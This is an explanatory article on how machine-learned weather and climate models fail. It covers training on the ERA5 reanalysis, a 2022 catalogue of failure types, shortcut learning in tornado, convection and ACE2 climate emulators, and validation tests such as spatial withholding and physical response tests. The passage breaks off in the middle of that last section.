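# How AI models of weather and climate fail: faulty strategies, false plausibility, misuse outside their range, and weak robustness

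## What is a learned model of weather or climate, and in what ways can it go wrong?

A learned model of weather or climate is a computer program that developers fit to decades of past weather records by tuning a large set of adjustable values. It uses those values to turn a long list of numbers describing the atmosphere into another list, such as the winds and temperatures six hours later. The older kind of program, the physics-based model, computes the later state from equations of motion, heat and moisture. Meteorologists also call that approach numerical weather prediction, and they use "AI", "data-driven" and "machine-learning" more or less interchangeably for the learned kind. Learned models moved from research into daily forecasting within about three years of 2022, and they now match or beat physics-based models on most average scores. They also fail in ways of their own, which are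 easier to understand knowing that most of them learn from the output of a physics-based model.

### Physics-based forecasts and the record of past weather

Physical laws describe how air moves, warms and carries water, but the equations that express them are mostly non-linear and have no exact solution, so weather services solve them approximately. *Numerical Weather Prediction*, from the Republic Hydrometeorological Service of Serbia, explains that they divide the atmosphere into grid boxes and calculate new values for every box at every time step. The University of British Columbia stresses that all the boxes have to advance together, because the weather in each box depends on the weather in the boxes around it. The equations can't capture processes smaller than a box, such as friction over tall trees and eddies around buildings, two examples from Colorado State University lecture notes.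 A separate formula, called a parameterization, has to estimate the combined effect of these processes.

A forecast also needs a starting point, and nobody can measure the whole atmosphere at once. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes around 60 million of them available to its physics-based model (ECMWF, *From space to forecast*, 2026). Most come from some 90 satellite instruments. These detect radiation, from which temperature and humidity have to be inferred. The centre then combines the observations with a short forecast it made a little earlier, a procedure called data assimilation (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The result, called the analysis, is the centre's best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and the starting point for the next forecast.

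A reanalysis applies the same blending to the past. It has a value for every place and every hour, even where there were no instruments, hence the nickname "maps without gaps" mentioned in ECMWF's *Fact sheet*. It uses one modern model and one assimilation system for the whole period, which avoids the jumps that software upgrades would cause in an archive of old analyses (ECMWF, 2020). Developers train most learned models on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, with grid points about 28 km apart at the equator. ERA5 is a very good reconstruction, but where observations are sparse, more of each value comes from the physics-based model.

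### Training on a reanalysis

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe a Google DeepMind model that makes a convenient worked example. Its input consists of two snapshots of global weather, the current one and one from six hours earlier. A snapshot covers 1,038,240 grid points with 227 values at each: five for the surface, and six quantities such as wind, temperature and humidity at 37 heights. That comes to about 236 million numbers. The output is the snapshot six hours ahead:

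X̂(t + 6 h) = f( X(t), X(t − 6 h); θ )

Here X is a snapshot, the hat marks a prediction, and θ stands for the 36.7 million adjustable values inside the neural network f. Training means finding a good θ. The team took snapshots from ERA5 for the years 1979 to 2017, had the network predict what followed, and compared the prediction with what ERA5 holds for that hour:

error = average over all points, variables and heights of w · (X̂ − X_ERA5)²

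A standard procedure called gradient descent works out which small change to each of the 36.7 million values would lower the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with other dates. Training GraphCast this way took about four weeks on 32 specialised processors. The trained model produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one such processor.

The weights w reflect what the developers care about. GraphCast's error measure gave the lowest weights to the top of the atmosphere, which is also where GraphCast was most often less accurate than the physics-based forecast. A learned model becomes good at what its error measure rewards, and many of the failures in this field start from a gap between that measure and what a forecaster wants.

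Each pass through GraphCast's network predicts the weather six hours ahead, so a ten-day forecast takes forty passes. After the first pass, the model takes its own output as input, so an error in one prediction carries into the next. Lam and colleagues prepared the model for this by measuring the training error over chains of predictions, which they lengthened from one step to twelve (three days) during training.

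The training procedure contains no laws of physics. If winds and pressures in ERA5 keep a certain balance, the model will tend to learn it because reproducing it lowers the error. But nothing forces the balance to hold for an input unlike the training data. McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom (2024) conclude in *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* that such a model could produce a solution that violates the laws of physics.

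Not all learned models are trained on reanalysis alone. A live forecast starts from today's operational analysis, which differs somewhat from ERA5, so developers often add a second, shorter round of training on operational analyses. ECMWF trained the current version of its learned ensemble on ERA5 data for 1979–2022 over 300,000 steps, then on operational analyses for 2018–2024 over another 7,900. It is also testing a prototype that learns from observations alone, so far using only some of the available instruments.

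### The families of learned models

GraphCast is a deterministic model, which means it returns a single forecast with no estimate of its uncertainty. AIFS Single is also deterministic. ECMWF put it into operation alongside its physics-based system on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

An ensemble forecast is a set of possible futures whose spread should match the real uncertainty. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) produces one with a diffusion model, the type of generative model behind many image generators. Each forecast step begins with random noise, which the network refines over repeated passes into a weather state that fits the two states before it. Starting from different noise produces a different future. GenCast therefore draws samples from p(X(t+1) | X(t), X(t−1)), while GraphCast gives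 a single estimate of X(t+1). A 15-day forecast consists of thirty twelve-hour steps and takes about eight minutes, and the user can generate as many forecasts as the hardware allows. ECMWF's own learned ensemble, which produces 51 forecasts at a time, followed on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025).

Emulators imitate a physics-based model or a reanalysis, often over months or decades instead of days. GenCast's developers designed it for forecasts of up to about two weeks. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* contrasts it with NeuralGCM and ACE2, which don't have that restriction, and then runs GenCast for four months to test it beyond its intended range. For forecasts several weeks ahead, ECMWF has an experimental learned model that reaches six weeks.

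Other learned models do only part of the job. A learned parameterization replaces one component of a physics-based model. In the Korean weather service's model, a neural network for radiation ran up to 2,000 times faster than the original scheme with little loss of accuracy (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies). NeuralGCM goes further, keeping the equations for the large-scale flow but learning the small-scale processes. Downscaling adds fine detail to a coarse forecast, for instance by turning the rain fields of the learned model FuXi into a map of China with one-kilometre spacing. Short-range rain forecasting, or nowcasting, extends a sequence of radar images by minutes or a few hours. Learned models did well at this early on because good equations and numerical methods are harder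 to find at that range. Many of these systems are hybrids, which combine a learned and a physics-based model. In the most common design, the learned part corrects the output of the physics-based part.

Some learned models are very small by comparison. Since the late 2000s, one neural network has predicted when the shallow waters of the Texas coast will turn cold enough to stun sea turtles. McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom describe how barge operators voluntarily stop traffic and volunteers get ready based on its forecasts, which extend up to 120 hours ahead.

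### Why the average scores inspire confidence

The usual test counts the targets on which a learned model has a lower error than a physics-based forecast. A target is one combination of variable, height and lead time, such as the temperature at about five kilometres three days ahead. GraphCast had a significantly lower error than ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets. Without the two highest levels of the atmosphere, the figure rises to 99.7% of the remaining 1,180. GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets in the published study (97.4% in the preprint).

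Daily operation has confirmed this, at least on average. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its learned system has errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based one for most variables, out to 15 days. The US National Hurricane Center began using learned models in June 2025. A report in The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), cites a Google DeepMind paper in which the company's model gained about one day of accuracy, making its three-day forecasts as good as earlier two-day forecasts.

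These comparisons have some limitations. Lam and colleagues and Price and colleagues both scored their own models against ERA5, the dataset they had trained them on, but scored the European forecasts against ECMWF's analyses. Messori and colleagues note that using ERA5 as the reference can favour a learned model. They cite a study of winds over California in which learned models matched but did not beat the global physics-based forecasts when both were scored against station measurements. Both Google teams also left rain out of their headline results because they did not trust the rain data in ERA5. The ECMWF evaluation that found the lower errors also found that the learned system tends to underestimate how strong tropical cyclones will become.

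A model can have an excellent average score despite that last finding, because a single storm contributes very little to the average. The GraphCast test used about 730 forecasts. A storm the size of Turkey covers roughly 0.15% of the globe, so if it appears in one of those forecasts, it makes up about one part in half a million of the average. If the model's error inside that storm is ten times its usual error, the squared error there is a hundred times the usual, but the average squared error rises by only about 0.02%. Messori and colleagues complain more generally that the headline results average over the whole globe and all available days, while users benefit most from accurate forecasts of extremes.

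### The 2022 catalogue of failures

*Why we need to focus on developing ethical, responsible, and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2022) is a position paper on ethics that catalogues what can go wrong when environmental scientists use learned models. It was published in April 2022, some months before GraphCast appeared. The four researchers, who came from computer science, engineering, atmospheric research and public policy, argued against the belief that environmental science, because its data come from observations and its algorithms are only mathematics, is immune to the harms that biased software had caused in criminal justice and finance.

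The catalogue has thirteen entries in three groups. Three entries concern the training data, which may be unrepresentative, carry wrong labels, or contain material that somebody falsified. Hail reports, for example, cluster where people live, so a model trained on them will tend to predict hail in towns and miss it in the countryside. Four entries concern the workforce and society, among them the carbon emissions of computing and the risk that free global products undercut local weather services. The remaining six concern the model:

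1. the choices that developers make in training it;
2. it learns a faulty strategy;
3. it learns to fake something plausible;
4. people use it in inappropriate situations;
5. people deploy it although it is not trustworthy;
6. it lacks robustness.

The first of these is more a source of failures than a failure itself. A developer who picks a coarse grid for a model of urban heat may average away the extremes in a small neighbourhood, and the resulting failure then belongs under one of the other headings. The fifth resembles the fourth, because in both cases people rely on a model where nobody has shown that it works. The paper's example of the fifth is an earthquake-damage system that a company delivered to Seattle before it was ready. Setting the first aside and combining the fourth and fifth leaves four distinct kinds.

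A *faulty strategy* is a rule that works on the training data but does not reflect how the world works. One example is a tornado model that kept giving high tornado probabilities when the radar image was mostly noise.

*False plausibility* means output that looks realistic or scores well but is physically or factually wrong. The catalogue applies the term to generative models, which can fill a hole in radar coverage with a weather feature that never existed. It applies equally to a forecast that has a low average error but contains winds and pressures that could not occur together.

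Using a model outside its *validity range* means using it beyond the conditions, places, times and purposes for which someone has shown it to work. For example, a learned parameterization often performs quite poorly, and without warning, when moved to the opposite hemisphere, where many common variables change sign.

*Robustness* is the ability to keep working, or to fail visibly and mildly, when inputs are noisy, missing, unusual or manipulated. While preparing a workshop tutorial, a researcher gave a simple temperature model an input two standard deviations outside its training data, and the model predicted a temperature hotter than the surface of the sun. That failure was easy to see, but an error of five degrees would have passed unnoticed.

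The kinds of failure overlap, as McGovern and colleagues acknowledge. They write that robustness could also go under inappropriate use, adversarial data or lack of trust, and that faulty strategies could go under training data, since the misleading pattern is in the data before any model learns it. They also classify the tornado model inconsistently, as a faulty strategy in the text but as a case of faking something plausible in the caption of the figure that shows it.

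The hemisphere example could go under all four headings. The model relied on a sign that happened to be constant in its training region, which is a faulty strategy. Someone then used the model outside its valid range, which is misuse. If the output still looks like weather, it is falsely plausible, and the lack of any warning shows weak robustness. The headings are still worth keeping separate because investigators would look for these faults in different places. They would find the faulty strategy by examining the model's internal rules and the misuse by checking the documentation of its tests, and neither search would reveal the other fault.

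McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom later summarised another scheme, which sorts biases by origin: institutions and history, data, the statistical model, and human judgement. In one of their examples, predictions of tropical cyclone formation become more likely after sunrise because of how institutions examine visible-light satellite images. This scheme helps to trace an error back to its source. The model-related entries of 2022 are more useful to someone who has a suspicious forecast and does not yet know the cause.

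The catalogue provides only modest evidence. The paper describes its list as "nonexhaustive" and supports it with examples such as one tornado model, one city's earthquake maps, and an accident during the preparation of a tutorial. Such examples show that a failure can happen, but the paper doesn't measure how often, so it gives no basis for ranking the four kinds by how common or serious they are. Its examples also come mostly from small models built for a single task, so whether a global model trained on forty years of ERA5 fails in the same ways is a question for later experiments.

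## How can a model score well for the wrong reasons?

Training lowers a model's average error on past data, and the model can learn any rule that lowers it. A rule that works only by coincidence can fit the past as well as one that reflects how the atmosphere works, and the two can't be told apart by their error until the coincidence ends.

### Why a low error rewards coincidences

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem across machine learning, defines relevant inputs as those that a model's designers want it to use. A correlation between any other input and the quantity to predict is spurious, however strong it is. A model that bases its output on a spurious correlation has taken a shortcut. In the survey's running example, a model sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear against water, so the model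 can classify most pictures correctly from the background alone, but it then misclassifies a landbird in front of a lake.

Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, introduce meteorologists to the problem using the example of an image classifier that recognised some horses by a source tag printed on the photograph and others by nearby poles. Outside the training pictures, relying on the tag would make it miss horses, and relying on poles would make it report horses where there were none.

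Waterbirds live near water, so that correlation exists in the world, while the source tag got into the data because of how somebody collected the pictures. Collecting more pictures in the same way won't remove either correlation. Calude and Longo (2017), cited by Mitchell and colleagues, showed that all data sets contain spurious correlations, so even careful collection doesn't remove the risk entirely.

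Models often take the shortcut even when the relevant inputs are also available. One reason is that the relevant input may be noisy and the coincidental one smooth, in which case relying on the coincidental one may predict the training data better and so give a lower error. According to the survey, very large models can also memorise the few training cases in which the shortcut fails, and training on those cases then no longer moves the model towards using the relevant inputs.

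A small calculation with invented numbers shows how little the error may reveal. Suppose that over some decades the land warmed by 1.2 K and the sea surface by 0.6 K, while carbon dioxide (CO2) rose by an amount that counts as one unit. A model with two adjustable values, a and b, computes

land warming = a × (sea warming) + b × (CO2 rise)

It fits the record exactly whenever 0.6a + b = 1.2, and infinitely many pairs of a and b satisfy that equation. The table lists three of these pairs and what each predicts if the sea warms by 2 K while CO2 stays the same.

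| Illustrative model | a | b | Error on the record | Land warming for a sea 2 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All credit to the sea | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 K |
| All credit to CO2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 K |
| Gradient descent, starting from a = b = 0 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0 | 1.06 K |

Standard training would produce the model in the last row, but its prediction depends on the units. If the same rise in CO2 counts as two units instead of one, gradient descent ends at a model that predicts 0.33 K. This change of units alters the prediction by a factor of three without changing the fit. The problem is somewhat less severe in real records, because the sea also warms and cools from year to year while CO2 keeps rising, and those fluctuations contain some information about what the sea does on its own.

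Developers guard against overfitting by holding back part of the data for a final test. This exposes a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a coincidence running through the whole record. Sea temperature and CO2 rise together throughout the invented record, including any held-back year, so all three models pass. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, withheld 1996–2010 and 2020 from an emulator's training, but trained it on years before and after. The sea temperature and CO2 of 2003 therefore lie between values in its training data, in roughly the usual combination. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) therefore treats good performance on the historical period as necessary but not sufficient for a credible climate model.

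### The tornado model and the noisy image

The tornado model in the 2022 catalogue is a neural network that estimates the probability of a tornado from radar reflectivity, the strength of the echo from rain and hail. It builds on a design by Lagerquist and colleagues (2020), which predicts tornadoes in the next hour from radar images of a storm and a nearby vertical profile of temperature, humidity and wind. Chase and McGovern examined the model by adding random noise to the reflectivity. Noise destroys the shapes that forecasters look for in a storm, so the probability should fall as more is added. McGovern and colleagues report that the probability stayed high even when the image was mostly noise.

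They don't identify the rule behind this. If the tested version also received the vertical profile, it may have relied on that and largely ignored the radar. Such a model would score reasonably well, because tornadoes cluster on days with strong wind shear and unstable air, but it would be poor at telling which of several storms on such a day is dangerous. Or the network may respond to rough texture and high values in the image, which are found in both intense storms and noise. That rule would produce false alarms whenever a radar malfunctions.

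The test may reveal little about how the model handles ordinary storms, because an image of noise is unlike anything in the training data. A fairer test would use the radar image of a different, harmless storm and leave the other inputs unchanged, so that every input looked normal. The finding shows that the model could give a high probability without a recognisable storm on the radar, but not how many of its correct forecasts relied on the faulty rule.

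### Reports that follow roads and towns

Tornado reports cluster where people live, just as hail reports do. McGovern and colleagues reproduce maps from Allen and Tippett (2015) and Potvin and colleagues (2019) in which the reports trace roads and cities. Even without a population map, a model can learn this pattern from latitude and longitude, terrain height, or any other input that differs between towns and open country.

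The usual test makes the problem worse, because it scores the model against more reports of the same kind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a town and an area of farmland each have ten hail days a year, and that people report nine of the town's but only two of the farmland's. A model that predicts hail on only the reported days gets a perfect score. A model that correctly predicts all twenty hail days is marked down for nine false alarms, eight of them on the farmland. Anyone choosing by score would pick the first model, even though it predicts less hail on the farmland only because fewer people live there to report it.

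People tend to overestimate wind speed and to round it to multiples of five, such as 60, 65 or 70 knots. Rounding does little harm to a model that predicts average speed, since upward and downward rounding roughly cancel. It matters more when the model has to classify winds as severe or not, because the American threshold of 50 knots is a multiple of five and an observer can easily report a 48-knot gust as 50. The overestimates don't cancel in either case. A model trained on these reports will learn to predict winds that are too strong, and its predictions will look accurate when tested against other people's reports, which tend to be too high as well.

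Replacing people with instruments changes the bias but doesn't necessarily remove it. Radar-based estimates, for example, are known to overpredict hail. People's choices about where to put instruments can also introduce bias. The US Environmental Protection Agency runs just over 1,100 air-quality sensors, spread fairly evenly over the country. When the catalogue was written, private buyers had installed more than 5,500 cheaper sensors, made by PurpleAir, in neighbourhoods that were significantly whiter and richer than the national average (deSouza and Kinney, 2021, cited in McGovern et al.). A model trained on the PurpleAir network would have five times as many sensors to learn from, but less data on the air in poor districts than the sensor count suggests.

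Sparse training data causes errors even where the measurements are good. McGovern and colleagues describe a model of solar radiation, trained on several sites in Oklahoma, that made larger errors in the state's western Panhandle than in the centre. The Panhandle's weather made up a small part of the training data, so mistakes there added little to the total error and training did little to correct them.

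### Learned convection that took effects for causes

The reporting biases come from how people collected the data. The learned convection model still learned a misleading rule, even though its data were complete and came from a simulation.

Convection is the rising of warm, moist air that produces showers and thunderstorms. In a global model, a parameterization estimates how much convection heats and dries each column of air. Noah Brenowitz and Christopher Bretherton trained a neural network to do this. They took a simulation of an ocean-covered planet with a 4 km grid, fine enough to represent large storms directly, and averaged it over boxes 160 km wide. The network used the temperature and humidity at every height in a box to predict the heating and moistening that the coarse grid could not compute.

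Their first paper, *Prognostic Validation of a Neural Network Unified Physics Parameterization* (2018), tested the network in a single column, with the influence of the surrounding air supplied from the simulation. The network ran stably once they trained it on the error accumulated over several time steps instead of one. In *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-Graining* (2019), they coupled such a network to a physics-based model of the large-scale flow, so that its heating could change the winds, which could then change its inputs, and the simulations crashed within a few days.

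To find out why, they calculated how the network's output changes when each input changes slightly. The output depended strongly on the air above about 10 km. Deep storms reach that height and alter the temperature and humidity there, so in the training data the state of the upper air is an excellent sign of rain below, even though the upper air does very little to start a storm.

A network that reverses cause and effect can still score well on a fixed data set, because the upper air and the rain change together whichever drives the other. The error matters once the network is part of a running model. If a passing wave moistens the air at 12 km, the network heats the column as if a storm were present. The heating makes air rise, which disturbs the upper levels further, and the network responds with still more heating. The real atmosphere has no such loop, because moist air at 12 km can't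 set off a thunderstorm without warm, humid air lower down.

Brenowitz and Bretherton removed the temperature and humidity above that height from the inputs. The network then had to estimate convection from conditions in the lower air, which cause it, and the coupled simulations stopped crashing. These simulations also predicted the following days' weather better than a coarse simulation with no parameterization, although their average climate slowly drifted.

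Removing an informative input can never lower the best error that a model can reach on its training data, so a developer who judged the two networks only by that error would have kept the unstable one. The fix also required knowledge from outside the data, namely that storms moisten the upper air and not the other way round. Its success does not prove that the network had learned this relationship backwards, because removing an input cuts every feedback through it in either case. *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (2020), a later paper with Beucler and Pritchard, gives more direct support for the feedback explanation. It joined simplified versions of the networks to equations for atmospheric waves and found that coupled models became unstable when the network amplified waves travelling faster than about 5 metres per second, while growing waves that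 stayed in place did not cause a crash.

### Carbon dioxide in the ACE2 emulators

ACE2 is a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Watt-Meyer and colleagues introduced it in 2025, with one version trained on ERA5 and another on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model from a US government laboratory. It simulates the atmosphere in six-hour steps and takes sea surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight and the global CO2 concentration as external inputs. Given the observed values of these inputs, it reproduces the warming of recent decades.

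It faces the same ambiguity as the invented record, because the sea warmed while CO2 rose, but here there is independent evidence of the right answer. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, point to experiments in which physics-based models received the observed sea temperatures but kept CO2 at its pre-industrial level. These models still reproduced the historical warming of the global average. A warmer sea sends warmer, moister air over the land and increases the heat radiation reaching the ground, so most of the land's warming follows from the sea's.

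Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, tested the version trained on SHiELD by holding CO2 at its 1979 level while letting the sea warm as it did in reality. The emulator warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, much less than SHiELD did under the same conditions. Too much of the emulator's warming had depended on CO2. In a harsher test, which raised the sea temperature by 4 K everywhere and left CO2 at historical levels, the air over land became cooler.

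A newer version, ACE2.5-ERA5, has the same problem. It is a tenth the size of its predecessor, uses daily time steps and produces ensembles. With observed inputs, its global temperature follows the record from 1940 to 2020 with an error of 0.05 K. But when CO2 is held at its 1940 value, the warming trend over 1980–2019 drops to about half of ERA5's. McGibbon and colleagues call this a shortcut and a known failure of training on ERA5 alone, and they warn users not to use the model to separate the effects of CO2 and sea temperature. Since the shortcut persisted through these design changes, its cause is probably in the data.

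Some of what these emulators learned about CO2 is correct. The stratosphere, the layer above the weather, has cooled over recent decades, mainly because CO2 there radiates heat to space. In ACE2.5-ERA5, this cooling disappears when CO2 is held constant, as it should. Removing CO2 as an input would therefore remove a correct rule along with the faulty one.

A third version of ACE2, coupled to a simplified ocean, shows a related fault. Its developers trained it on climates that had already settled at one, two and four times the recent CO2 concentration. Each concentration matched one climate, so the emulator could treat CO2 as a label for the climate it should produce. When Clark and colleagues quadrupled CO2 abruptly, the lower atmosphere reached its final state in roughly 90 days, although the ocean had hardly begun to warm. Rainfall initially dropped by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times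 as much as in SHiELD.

CO2 offers another shortcut. Because it rises almost steadily, a model can infer the date from its concentration. A value of 363 parts per million points to 1997, when a major El Niño began, so a model could learn to produce El Niño weather at that value. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of climate emulators whose organisers barred CO2 as an input for this reason. Participants trained their models on ERA5 data up to 2014, then had to simulate the years to 2024 from observed sea temperature and sea ice.

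Without CO2 as an input, the Seattle group's entry, ACE2.1-ERA5, underestimated the warming in both its training years and the ten test years. Several competitors, including ArchesWeather and NeuralGCM, came closer, so the sea temperatures evidently contain enough information. Yermakov and colleagues note that the sea's trend is small compared with its seasonal and year-to-year swings. That makes it a noisier signal than CO2, and a model tends to rely on the shortcut when the alternative is noisier. The comparison with the older ACE2 is imperfect, because ACE2.1-ERA5 trained on 1979–2008, while the older version also trained on 1940–1978 and most of the 2010s, and some details of the network differed.

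Excluding CO2 as an input also leaves part of the ambiguity. In the invented record, it would force b to zero and a to 2, which would attribute any direct effect of CO2 to the sea. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that the emulators can still pick up effects of greenhouse gases through their correlation with sea temperature, whether or not the sea causes those effects.

### Separating the causes, or hiding the inputs

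Clark and colleagues attacked the correlation itself. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, with a sea that warmed by 1 K a year and a CO2 concentration that jumped to a new random value every 30 days:

CO2 = 2ⁿ × X₀, with n drawn evenly between −2 and 2

X₀ was one, two or four times the 1997 CO2 concentration, with three runs for each, so concentrations ranged from a quarter of the 1997 level to sixteen times that level. The 30-day interval was chosen to give the stratosphere time to adjust to each jump. In these runs, CO2 barely predicts the temperature of the sea, and a model that relies on CO2 to predict the land's warming makes large errors.

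This works for the same reason that two equations can determine two unknowns. If the invented record also included a run with the sea 2 K warmer, CO2 unchanged and 3.6 K of land warming, only a = 1.8 and b = 0.12 would fit both the original data and this run.

The new emulator was trained on 90 simulated years, a third of them from the random-CO2 runs, while its predecessors had used 120 or more. The emulator matched SHiELD when CO2 was fixed at the 1979 level, and its error in the pattern of warming was 0.22 K when the sea was 4 K warmer. Clark and colleagues also trained a control model on 90 years without the random-CO2 runs. The control predicted near-surface temperature reasonably well in the fixed-CO2 test but did poorly in the harsher tests, so a mild test alone might not have revealed its flaws. Constraining the emulator to conserve energy did not clearly improve its results in either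 of the tests with a prescribed sea.

Only a simulation can supply such runs, because nobody can set the real atmosphere's CO2 at random. An emulator trained this way therefore inherits the errors of the physics-based model behind it. Methane and aerosols would need separate runs.

Yermakov and colleagues tried a remedy that requires only ERA5 data. At each training step they hid a random selection of up to 20 of the emulator's 43 inputs, replaced each with its average value and told the network which ones were missing, but still required it to predict everything. A network that relies on a single input does badly whenever that input is hidden, so this masking should encourage it to rely on more of them. They also subtracted the global average surface temperature from every temperature field, supplied that average as a separate input and added it back at the end. The network then has to predict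 only departures from the average, which change less than the temperatures themselves as the climate warms.

The table gives Yermakov and colleagues' results for near-surface air temperature in 2015–2024, a period outside the training data of all the models. The trend error is the model's trend minus ERA5's. They trained each variant once on a one-degree grid and five times on a four-degree grid, which takes less computing. The table shows averages for the four-degree runs.

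| Change to the training | Error, 1° grid | Trend error, 1° grid | Error, 4° grid | Trend error, 4° grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 K | −0.30 K per decade | 0.51 K | −0.34 K per decade |
| Masking only | 0.51 K | −0.24 K per decade | 0.48 K | −0.27 K per decade |
| Average removed only | 0.40 K | −0.28 K per decade | 0.26 K | −0.23 K per decade |
| Both | 0.27 K | −0.18 K per decade | 0.17 K | −0.20 K per decade |

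The combination does best in every column, but every variant still warms too slowly. On the one-degree grid, overall error fell only from 0.30 to 0.27 K, which could be chance, since repeated training runs of the unmodified four-degree model varied by about 0.11 K. The four-degree results are more reliable, and there removing the average accounts for most of the improvement. On both grids, masking increased the error in the atmosphere's total water content over the test years.

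Yermakov and colleagues followed the rules of the 2026 comparison, so CO2 was not among the inputs they masked. Their experiment addresses the missing trend. No one has tested whether masking would stop an emulator that does receive CO2 from relying on it.

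## How would anyone notice a faulty strategy?

Clark and colleagues exposed the CO2 shortcut by changing one input and comparing the emulator with a physics-based model given the same change. Few developers have a matching physics-based model, and many don't know which input to suspect. The other tests range from stricter scoring to attempts to read the learned rule directly, and passing is stronger evidence in some cases than in others.

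### Withholding whole regions or periods

The easiest test requires changing only which data developers hold back. Picking test cases at random is fair if the cases are independent, but neighbouring places have similar weather, and so do successive days. If Tuesday's weather is in the training data and Wednesday's is in the test, a model can score well just because the two days are alike.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees above ground. They grouped inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 squares one kilometre wide, and trained a model to predict each square's biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 describing climate and terrain. They tested the model in two ways, first by withholding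 a random tenth of the squares from training at a time, and then by withholding whole clusters of squares up to 150 km across.

| Test | Share of variation explained (R²) | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random squares withheld | 0.53 | 56.5 (19%) |
| Whole clusters withheld | 0.14 | 77.5 (26%) |
| No model, always predicting the training average | – | 82 (27.7%) |

In a finer version of the test, they predicted one square at a time and deleted all training data within a chosen distance of it. R² was 0.50 with nothing deleted, about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. Biomass is correlated over roughly 120 km, so the model lost its skill at about the distance where nearby forest stops being informative about the biomass in a square.

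The fall in skill might have occurred because the withheld forest was of a kind that the training data lacked, in which case a model with sound rules would fail too. Ploton and colleagues therefore trained a second model on only the coordinates of each square, and it did about as well as the first at every distance. They also found that the 36 variables could predict a square's position to within about 25 km. The first model had evidently used the climate and satellite data to infer each square's location. A common check for spatial patterns in the remaining errors detected no problem.

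The stricter score does not suit every use, since someone who needs the biomass a few kilometres from a surveyed plot can reasonably expect an R² near 0.5. The score also depends on the size of the withheld blocks, and Ploton and colleagues concluded that their blocks were still too small to separate all the test squares from the training data.

Weather model developers mostly withhold whole years from training, or sometimes particular famous storms. That stops a model from scoring well just because it trained on the day before a test day, but it would not have exposed the CO2 shortcut.

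### Removing, scrambling or sweeping an input

Other tests change one input at a time. A developer can remove an input and retrain the model, or keep the trained model and shuffle that input's values among the test cases, so that each case gets a value from another day. Either way, a large rise in error means the input is important.

Shuffling an input measures how much a particular model relies on it, while removing the input and retraining measures whether the remaining data can replace it. In the previous section's invented warming record, a model retrained without CO2 still fits perfectly because the sea temperature can explain all the warming. A model retrained without the sea temperature also fits perfectly, so removal makes both inputs look unimportant. Shuffling CO2, however, does not affect a model that uses only the sea temperature, but it ruins the predictions of one that uses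 only CO2.

Shuffling can also mislead, because it creates combinations that never occur, such as deep snow at 30 °C, and a network's response to those may have little to do with its behaviour on real days. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, like the temperatures at neighbouring heights, a model may rely partly on each, and shuffling only one then understates how much the model depends on them. Shuffling them together helps. Even a correct importance score doesn't show that the reliance is wrong. The convection network relied heavily on the air above 10 km, and it took a meteorologist to see that this reversed cause and effect.

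A partial dependence plot also shows how a model's predictions change, on average, as one input changes. The developer sets that input to the same value in every test case, averages the predictions, and repeats this across the input's range. If the curve bends the wrong way, for example if hail risk falls as the air becomes more unstable, the developer has good reason to be suspicious. But the averaging can hide a rule completely. A south wind brings warm air in the Northern Hemisphere and cold air in the Southern, so a global model that had learned this could produce an almost flat curve because the two effects cancel. A model that ignored the wind could produce the same curve.

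### Disturbing the weather and checking the response

Physical response tests start from what meteorologists know about the atmosphere. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, applied four of them to Pangu-Weather, a global learned model trained on ERA5. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, added a local disturbance and computed each step as

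x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

N is Pangu-Weather, x is the state of the atmosphere, and x̄ is its seasonal average. The expression in brackets is the change the model would make to the average state on its own. Subtracting it keeps an undisturbed atmosphere unchanged, so any change comes from the disturbance. The term f is a steady heating, which is zero in all but one experiment.

Hakim and Masanam expected the model to fail. Nothing in its training prevents a local disturbance from affecting the whole globe at once, though this can't happen in real air. But the disturbances spread outwards at plausible speeds. Heating the tropical air by 0.1 K a day produced the expected wind pattern nearby and a train of waves that reached North America and grew for 20 days. In what they call a particularly hard test, they lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface, about five kilometres up, by 100 metres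 in one place and left the wind unchanged. After an hour, air was flowing into the low at 5 metres per second. After three hours, the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise. After six, it blew nearly parallel to the height contours, as theory requires at that latitude.

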